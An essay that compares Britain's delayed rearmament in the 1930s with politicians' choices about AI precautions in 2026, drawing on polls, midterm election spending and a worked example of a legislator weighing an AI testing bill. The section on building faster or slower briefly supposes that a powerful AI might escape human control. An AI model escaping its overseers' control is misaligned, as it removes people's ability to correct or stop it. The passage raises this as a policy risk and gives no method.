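Machine tools were still scarce in the last months of peace. Grimwood, in *Aftermath of Munich*, a thesis on rearmament in 1938 and 1939, finds that firms were then waiting 50 to 60 weeks for delivery, and that this news finally ended ministers' opposition to a Ministry of Supply. Churchill had wanted machine tools ordered before the 1935 election. Those early orders would have been cheap, and the delay in placing them is the hardest to excuse by poverty or fear of the voters.

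### The army and the fall of France

Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940 and defeated France in six weeks. If an earlier start to rearmament could have prevented that defeat, it would have made Britain far safer than extra fighters to defend London could have.

In *The Pity of Peace*, Ferguson (2006) argues that Britain should have built more ships and tanks, conscripted the unemployed and prepared an army that Germany could not ignore. About 14 per cent of insured workers were still unemployed in January 1939. Grimwood also thinks that a substantial British force might have prolonged the Battle of France or even won it, and so postponed or avoided the air battle over Britain.

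It is doubtful that starting earlier would have left Britain safer unless its effort had been very large. When ministers revived the plan for a continental army in February 1939, they had in mind six regular and four part-time divisions, whereas German generals estimated that France had about 100. Weapons were not the Allies' main problem. Germany had fewer tanks than France in 1940. Dunbabin adds in *British Rearmament in the 1930s* that Britain made slightly more tanks than Germany in the first nine months of the war, though the German tanks were distinctly heavier.

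Dunbabin also points out that Hitler had meant to attack in January 1940. He thinks the Allies would probably have repulsed the attack, at least on paper, and that Chamberlain's reputation would now be far higher. If he is right, historians might have judged almost the same British forces adequate had the attack come four months earlier. The defeat of 1940 is therefore a poor test of whether Britain rearmed too late.

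### Could a stronger Britain have deterred Hitler?

Churchill argued after the war that firmness and timely rearmament would have prevented it. Those who share his view think a well-armed Britain could have made Hitler back down, or encouraged his opponents in Germany to overthrow him.

Ministers had tried a version of this in 1934. Chamberlain wanted an air force "of a size and efficiency calculated to inspire respect" in a possible enemy. But Scheme A did not slow German expansion, and the official historian doubts that it could have. With few reserves and no serious army behind it, the enlarged air force looked like a bluff, and there is some evidence that the Germans saw Scheme C partly that way. The historian adds that announcing an expansion might have tempted Germany to strike before Britain was ready. A supporter of Churchill could fairly reply that Britain never tested a real deterrent.

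Ferguson's best evidence comes from the Munich crisis. Hitler had planned to destroy Czechoslovakia by force, but he told General Jodl that he could not attack it without warning because he would then have to fight Britain and France, which he was unable to do. General Beck, chief of the army's general staff, thought the plan so dangerous that he resigned in August 1938. So the risk of war with Britain made Hitler hesitate even when Britain had only six modern fighter squadrons.

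A year later Britain was far stronger and had promised to help Poland, yet Hitler invaded Poland anyway. By then he had seen Britain give way at Munich and had signed a pact with the Soviet Union, so he had less reason to believe the promise or to fear a war on two fronts. The two crises suggest that he cared more about whether Britain would fight, and who would fight beside it, than about how many aircraft Britain had. If so, earlier rearmament would have helped to deter him mainly by making British ministers more willing to fight.

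### Was appeasement a way of buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that ministers made concessions to Germany because rearmament was not finished. They define appeasement as a strategy of sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. A government may adopt it to settle grievances for good, to free itself to face a greater threat, or to gain time to arm and find allies. Ripsman and Levy think Britain was chiefly trying to gain time. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected an eventual war, and believed that the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour by March 1936 but that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade.

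If this is correct, the late start did more harm than the table of squadrons shows. It contributed to Czechoslovakia's loss of independence, because ministers thought they could not risk fighting to defend it.

There is good evidence that ministers wanted time, but less evidence that Chamberlain expected war to follow. Grimwood thinks Chamberlain's main aim was to prevent war, and quotes a letter Chamberlain wrote four days after German troops entered Prague: "I never accept the view that war is inevitable." The historian Tim Bouverie told History Hit (2019) that Chamberlain refused to speed up rearmament after Munich, although Halifax and other ministers pressed him to. Grimwood, in a more qualified account, finds that Chamberlain accepted the need for more fighters, guns and civil defence but resisted a large army and conscription.

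Pischedda, a political scientist, accepts that ministers were trying to buy time but argues that Germany gained more from the delay. Between the Munich crisis and the outbreak of war, France's advantage in divisions on Germany's western border fell from 5 to 1 to only 2.5 to 1. Germany doubled its armoured divisions from three to six and nearly completed its western fortifications, which had been largely under construction in 1938. He calculates that the German air force grew by 179 per cent between October 1938 and September 1939 and the British by 91 per cent, though such rates depend heavily on which aircraft one counts.

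Germany also gained Czechoslovakia, which had 35 divisions and a large arms industry. Grimwood records that the Germans seized equipment for 15 infantry divisions there, and that Czech tanks equipped three more armoured divisions in 1940.

Pischedda relies a good deal on the military historian Williamson Murray, who concluded that a war in 1938 would have been hard but would have destroyed the Nazi regime with much smaller losses than the war that was actually fought. Murray is more confident than the evidence allows. France had no serious plans to invade Germany, and without a French invasion Germany would eventually have beaten the Czechs. Dunbabin collects estimates of how long that would have taken: about eight days according to Hitler, three weeks according to his generals, and a little over three months according to a later historian. The German army would have suffered severe losses,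 but Britain and France might then have been about as cautious as they were in the winter of 1939.

Ministers never properly compared the two sides' prospects. On 22 March 1938, ten days after German troops entered Austria, the Cabinet discussed whether to guarantee Czechoslovakia. One minister, not named in the minutes, accepted that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better to-morrow?" He feared that within a couple of years Germany could draw on the resources of eastern Europe and survive a long war. His colleagues answered that in two years the air force would at least have modern aircraft and the anti-aircraft defences would have modern weapons, but they did not address his point about Germany.

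Pischedda explains this by "competition neglect", people's tendency to focus on their own future strength and forget that a rival is growing too. He notes that ministers did not dispute the intelligence reports of rapid German growth, so they had not simply miscalculated. Inskip did not ask the Chiefs of Staff until 16 September what Germany would gain by absorbing Czechoslovakia without a fight. They had not finished the study when Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement two weeks later.

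The delay improved Britain's air defences, which proved vital once Germany had conquered France and could use airfields on the Channel coast. In 1938 Germany had no such bases, so its fighters could not have escorted bombers to London, and German plans assigned the air force to support the army. Ferguson reports that the general responsible for air operations against Britain thought his forces too weak for a war of destruction against it. In September 1938 Britain was least prepared for an air attack, and ministers did not know that this was the kind of attack Germany was least able to make.

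### "The bomber will always get through"

Fear of bombing had grown since the First World War, and Baldwin had helped to spread it. In *The Air Threat*, a speech to the Commons on 10 November, Baldwin (1932) warned that "the bomber will always get through" and that nobody could shield ordinary people from air attack.

Baldwin argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles of sky, often full of cloud. They could not put up enough fighters to be sure of finding the bombers. The only defence, he said, was to attack, which meant killing "more women and children more quickly than the enemy". He was arguing for international control of civil and military aviation. He warned that fear might deter people from war but was much more likely to make them want more arms.

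Critics later accused Baldwin of hiding danger from the public, yet this speech was one of the most alarming of the decade. He was willing to frighten people in support of disarmament, which was then both popular and government policy.

Churchill used the fear of bombing to argue for rearmament. In November 1934 he told the Commons that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London into the countryside, without food, shelter or sanitation. But someone who believed him could just as easily conclude that Britain should do almost anything to avoid war.

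### How many casualties did officials expect?

Official forecasts of bombing casualties were worse than anything Baldwin or Churchill said in public. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, traces them to a few raids in the First World War. German bombing killed or injured 4,820 people in Britain during that war, or 16 for each ton of bombs. In crowded London, the rate was 52 a ton in the night raids and 121 in the two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties a ton for densely populated areas, a third of them deaths.

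Planners then multiplied that figure by the weight of bombs they expected. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed that an enemy could drop 100 tons on London in the first 24 hours and less on the following days. Its estimate rose to 150 tons a day by 1934 and 644 tons a day by 1937, with a possible 3,500 tons on the first day.

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed an attack lasting 60 days, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. The total of 1.8 million equals 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days at 50 casualties a ton. *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter of the same history, shows how other departments applied this casualty rate. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between one million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would have required too much timber. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health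 sent local authorities a million burial forms.

Officials also expected panic. A group of psychiatrists suggested in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, and the head of the London police asked for about 17,000 soldiers to help control crowds leaving the city.

Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war, a tenth of the number officials had expected to die in the first two months. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008) puts the worst month at just over 16,000 people killed or seriously wounded, whereas the 1937 forecast implied 900,000 killed or injured every month.

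The comparison is a little unfair to the planners. The heavy raids began a year into the war, by which time Britain had radar, more fighters, shelters and schemes for evacuating children, and these precautions account for some of the difference. But the forecasts rested on very little evidence. Using the First World War average for the whole country instead of the figure for London would have cut the predicted casualties by about two-thirds. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier had come from, and the Ministry of Health could not challenge the Air Staff's estimates.

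Secrecy made such errors harder to correct. The government withheld its conclusions about bomb damage, partly to avoid alarming the public, and the Cabinet began to relax its ban on full disclosure of wartime plans only after Munich. The secrecy did little to keep people calm, because books, newspapers and films contained frightening pictures of war.

### Fear of bombing at Munich

Fear of bombing helped the case for a larger air force in 1934, but by 1938 it was helping the case for concessions. At the Cabinet meeting of 22 March, ministers said that exposing the British people to constant bombing was a responsibility "that no Government ought to take".

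On 24 September, after his second visit to Hitler, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had flown up the Thames over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had looked down at thousands of homes, asked himself what protection the government could give them, and felt that ministers "were in no position to justify waging war to-day".

An earlier start would have given him more guns, more modern fighters and a population that knew what shelters could do, so the risk would have looked smaller. But louder warnings about German bombers, without matching defences, might have made him even more reluctant to fight.

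It is hard to blame voters for Chamberlain's decision. Ferguson cites a poll taken soon after Germany annexed Austria, in which 43 per cent opposed promising help to Czechoslovakia, a third supported it and the rest had no opinion. At about the time of Chamberlain's second visit to Hitler, a survey by Mass-Observation, a group that studied everyday life and opinion, found 22 per cent in favour of appeasement and 40 per cent against. Neither survey is precise, but both show a divided public. Ministers' own fear of bombing seems to have restrained them at least as much as their fear of the electorate.

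## Does the case resemble politicians' choices about unpopular AI precautions?

The resemblance is only partial. Baldwin said that voters would have punished him for a precaution he thought necessary. AI precautions are measures such as licensing, mandatory testing or limits on development that a government takes before it is certain of the harm. In late 2026 most American voters favoured them, but few put AI first when they voted. The American and British governments seem to have held back more because of rivalry and growth than because of voters. Rearmament also meant building more weapons, while most AI precautions mean building AI more slowly or under conditions.

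### How writers on AI have used the 1930s

Both sides of the AI debate cite interwar Britain. In The Spectator's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), a writer from the campaign group ControlAI cites Churchill as a statesman who took scientists' warnings seriously. Churchill argued in a 1924 essay that science might soon produce weapons too powerful for the League of Nations to control. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, opens with the same Churchill essay but argues that the United States must stay ahead of China.

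Churchill's record is awkward for both. He became chancellor within months of publishing the essay, and in 1928 he persuaded his colleagues to make the Ten Year Rule renew automatically.

Hanson (2026), in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, counts the League, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Munich Agreement among the failures that should put people off AI treaties, though the Washington treaty did limit battleships for over a decade. Hanson, a military historian, also accuses Democrats of seizing on the alarm six weeks before an election. His charge is that politicians are exaggerating a danger to win votes, whereas Baldwin's critics accused him of hiding one.

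In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares fear of AI with the interwar fear that another war would wipe out European civilisation. He attributes that prediction to an unnamed British prime minister. The words come from Baldwin's 1932 speech on bombing, which he gave between terms as prime minister. They are a poor example of a false alarm because, although Baldwin and his officials greatly overestimated what bombers would do, the war came and killed tens of millions of people.

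None of these writers discusses Baldwin's own problem, which was whether a government could take a precaution that it expected voters to reject.

### Did officials agree on the danger?

By the spring of 1934, British officials and ministers agreed that Germany was the main long-term enemy. The army's planners thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939, though the Air Staff later thought 1942 more likely.

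Nothing public suggests a comparable agreement about AI in Washington or London. Historians learned what British ministers had agreed in 1934 only when the archives opened more than 30 years later, so governments may now hold views that outsiders don't know about. But the public forecasts about AI are much further apart than the British ones were, and they are about different questions.

- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80 per cent and perhaps 90.
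- ControlAI's writer says that many experts expect it within two to five years.
- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes him in a sceptical but worried essay, *AIpocalypse Now* (2026).
- Elon Musk sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of "killer robots" murdering everyone, according to Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, offered no number but said his intuition was that "we're toast".

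Mueller thinks such fears are extravagant. He also points out that a forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction can claim to have been 90 per cent right if everyone survives. One outcome therefore cannot confirm or refute such a forecast. The British planners' date was easier to check, and it turned out to be right.

The two cases also differ in who holds private information. In 1934 ministers knew things about Germany that voters did not, whereas politicians now discuss the danger from AI openly. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on extinction risk, collects public statements by officials, and ControlAI says that over a hundred British parliamentarians have backed its statement on the subject. AI companies are now the better-informed party, since they test their own models before anyone else sees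 them. Some of their leaders have asked for restraint, which Britain's aircraft manufacturers did not do in 1934. Ferguson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies "must slow the pace" of improvement and accept outside evaluators.

### Do voters oppose AI precautions?

American polls in the autumn of 2026 found broad support for caution on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of likely voters, 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats put safety before innovation. *Superintelligent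 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all.

It is harder to tell how much voters cared. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two pre-election polls in which almost nobody named AI as the top issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar result after the vote from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. But an exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a very different impression.

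| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | US adults | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | 1,007 likely voters, online | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12%, not sure 11% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Voters | Most important issue for their vote, free choice | AI or data centres, under 0.5% |
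| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Voters | Most important problem facing the country | AI, 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | What drove their vote | AI, 1% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Voters | Weight of AI and data centres in their vote | Crucial or major factor, 56% |

The last two rows can both be true. People readily agree that a subject matters when a pollster asks about it alone, but they tend to choose other subjects over AI when they have to pick a single issue. The economy came first in the New York Times/Siena poll, with 22 per cent. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, the large buildings of computers on which AI runs, and many people dislike these for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) names electricity prices as voters' chief worry about data centres.

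The questions about support share a weakness with the Peace Ballot, which asked people about disarmament by agreement without asking what Britain should do if other countries refused. Respondents can say that safety matters more than innovation without giving anything up. A harder question would be whether the government should make companies wait for test results even if Chinese companies did not have to. Some evidence on this comes from Stanciuc (2026), *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, which reports that voters in those two states ranked safety measures ahead of winning the AI race.

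British polls also show support for regulating AI, although the clearest ones date from before the recent alarm. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in January 2025, 87 per cent supported a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent wanted to ban AI smarter than people. ControlAI, a campaign group, paid for that poll and chose its subject. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, asked about 3,500 people a milder question in late 2024, and 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

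On this evidence, AI precautions are popular, at least in general terms. Baldwin had no polls and assumed that rearmament was unpopular. Politicians who say today that voters would not accept testing or licensing are contradicting the available polls.

### Did candidates lose by warning about AI?

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not co-ordinate with candidates. Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a somewhat higher total of $79 million from another tracker.

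The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its chief opponent, Public First, wants binding safeguards and also has industry backing, having received $40 million from Anthropic.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters rejected it. A nervous legislator might still draw the same kind of lesson from Bores's defeat that Conservatives drew from East Fulham.

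In the general election, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost all of them. In South Carolina it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Two groups attacked 11 candidates close to the industry, and all 11 lost. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost.

That last result suggests caution about the others. If a candidate's support for AI safety had changed many votes, it should have helped the Republicans too. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a landslide, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the landslide. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records favouring faster AI adoption, but this proves little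 without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek also found that the two parties' lawmakers were close on AI safety and far apart only on data centres.

Campaigns clearly thought the subject was useful. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message. Most of the advertisements dealt with household bills, tax breaks and corporate influence. A more alarming one, in Montana, featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

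One piece of evidence points the other way. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that candidates in harder seats used the message more. Neither explanation implies that voters punished candidates for the warning, but the figures do not rule that out.

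Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, wrote *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) the morning after the vote, before all the results were in. He writes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. He still expects the result to change policy. He argues that members of Congress had feared the industry's super PACs and would now fear them less. With large Democratic majorities, he thinks Congress will probably pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Such a bill would need several Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Hashim's forecast is much less certain than his account of the vote.

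Legislators' fear of the super PACs resembles Baldwin's fear of the voters more closely than anything in the polls does. In both cases politicians held back because they expected to be punished, and few had tested whether they would be.

### China, growth and the missing British bill

The Treasury did more than the voters to shape the British programme of 1934. American AI policy in 2026 looks similar in that the strongest resistance to precautions came from inside the government. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. In the same poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. A president guided mainly by fear of the voters would have moved towards more regulation. Perhaps he did not need to, because so few people voted on the issue.

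The argument about China has come partly from people with money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which a technology executive told Trump, "America Must Win the AI War". Andreessen, writing against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Their financial interest does not make them wrong about China. The service chiefs of the 1930s also had an interest in warning the Treasury of foreign threats, and some of those threats were real.

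Britain is a clearer case. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they had put it off for at least another year to prepare a broader one. Ministers also hoped to attract AI investment. Neither report suggested that they feared voters, who wanted the law according to the polls above. In May 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that could break into widely used software, ControlAI's writer complained that the government had only published a blog post and told businesses to improve their security.

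This is almost the reverse of Baldwin's account. He claimed that the government would have acted sooner if the public had let it. In Britain in 2025, the public appeared willing, and the government waited because of its own hopes for growth and because of another country.

### Building more or building more slowly

Rearmament added to Britain's military power, whereas licensing, testing and limits on development would restrain companies that are already making AI more powerful. People can therefore cite the same history for opposite policies, depending on which danger they have in mind.

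Someone who mainly fears that China will build the most powerful AI can compare China to 1930s Germany and conclude that the United States should build faster. On this view, a government that slows its own companies is repeating the disarmament of the 1920s. The comparison does not support building faster if the main fear is losing control of AI. More British fighters made a German attack less dangerous, but a more powerful American AI system would not make an uncontrollable one safer, and might itself escape control.

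For people with that second fear, the Disarmament Conference is a closer parallel than rearmament. British ministers held back their own arms while they tried to limit bombers by treaty, and they failed partly because airliners could be converted into bombers. An AI treaty would face a similar difficulty, since the chips that serve ordinary customers can also train new models. In late 2026 the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first and alone, but admitted that "unilateral pauses can't hold for long". The British experience gives him some reason to worry about that, since Germany was rearming while the conference sat.

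The other large difference is that historians could later check British estimates of the German air force, which were often wrong, against German records. No such record will ever exist for the risk of human extinction from AI in 2026. Forecasts of AI disaster are closer to the British estimates of bombing casualties, which officials based on a few raids in the First World War and which proved far too high.

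AI capabilities are easier to measure than AI harms. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Anthropic's new model much better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before. Like a count of German aircraft in the 1930s, that result shows what is possible, but not whether anyone will be harmed. Mandatory testing would give governments more of this information, so it is more like improving air intelligence than buying aircraft. It could help both people who want to race ahead with AI and people who want to stop.

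### Are AI precautions premature?

Many people think governments should wait, and one argument for waiting concerns the AI companies' motives. Ferguson quotes the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who calls the companies' appeal for common standards a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules that protect established firms from competitors. Sacks says outside evaluators would end up policing rivals, and companies worried about lawsuits are free to slow down on their own. He has a point about incentives, because a large company can afford compliance staff that a new one cannot. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which few firms can afford to build.

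A second argument is that experts have predicted catastrophe before. Hanson lists overpopulation, nuclear winter and climate change, and Mueller adds decades of forecasts of nuclear war. But some of those dangers may have receded partly because people took them seriously and acted. Mueller himself approves of a newspaper editorial arguing that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", and societies do not usually make that decision without being warned.

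Precautions can also be expensive, though their costs vary greatly. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary local bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data centres. Testing a handful of models before release would cost far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not decide the race. In its account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips, and hopes meanwhile to keep its models only a year or two behind by smuggling chips and stealing advances. If so, preventing smuggling and theft would do more to protect the American lead than skipping safety tests would. This argument holds for tests lasting weeks or months, but not for a pause of several years.

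People who want action now say that proof may come too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems weak enough to be harmless may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way, and that people will grow used to each small failure. Britain did get unmistakable warnings, such as Hitler's announcement of an air force in 1935, and used them to win support for more arms. Governments that rely on getting similar warnings about AI are gambling. But the argument also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the danger, and sceptics are entitled to press its supporters on that.

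LawAI, a research group on law and AI, proposes a middle course that it calls "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to act later. The British case is most useful to this part of the AI debate. Detailed rules for today's AI models could become outdated, as the biplanes of 1934 did. Machine tools and skilled workers would have kept their value, and their nearest equivalents for AI are trained government testers, a legal right to inspect models and a duty on companies to report accidents.

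### A legislator decides on a testing bill

Suppose a Republican member of the House won in November 2026 by 52 per cent to 48, or 156,000 votes to 144,000. A bill would require companies to submit their most powerful AI models to government tests before release. She thinks the tests are worth having but is afraid of losing her seat in 2028. She can check several of the beliefs behind that fear.

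The first is that her voters oppose testing. The national polls suggest otherwise, even among Republicans, but their questions are about safety in general. She needs a poll of her own district with questions that describe the bill and its likely drawbacks, including the chance that Chinese companies would release models sooner.

Next, she would have to believe that opponents of testing would change their vote because of it. If 1 per cent of her district's voters put AI first, as in Cygnal's survey, that is 3,000 people. Even if all of them had supported her and all switched to her opponent, she would still win by 6,000 votes. At 3 per cent, the Reuters/Ipsos figure, she would lose by 6,000 under the same extreme assumption. But if those 9,000 people resembled the sample in *Trump and AI*, about 6,800 would put safety first and only about 1,100 innovation. Voting for the bill would then be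 more likely to help than hurt her. This calculation could be wrong because people who care most about AI may not resemble everyone else. Some may work in the industry, and others may care only about a data centre near their home.

She may also fear an industry super PAC more than she fears the voters. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election and says it will be active in 2028. Its record in competitive general elections should reassure her, but primaries have fewer voters and less press coverage, and her party label won't protect her in one. She should look at what its money did in Republican primaries before deciding that it is harmless or that it would defeat her.

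Voters may also think they agreed to something other than what politicians then do. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote an AI bill, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails for AI in the midterms. This is a generous reading of the result, since most campaign advertisements on the subject concerned electricity bills and corporate influence. Baldwin asked for arms in the League's name and was then accused of betrayal. A legislator who campaigns against data centres and then votes for a national testing agency could face a milder version of the same complaint, which she can avoid by telling her constituents what the bill does.

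Finally, she might think that she needs a mandate before voting for the bill. Baldwin had some reason to say he needed one for rearmament, which depended on taxpayers, recruits and a large part of the engineering industry. A testing law requires a fairly small staff of experts and compliance from a few companies. A long pause in AI development would affect many more people, so the case for asking voters first would be stronger.
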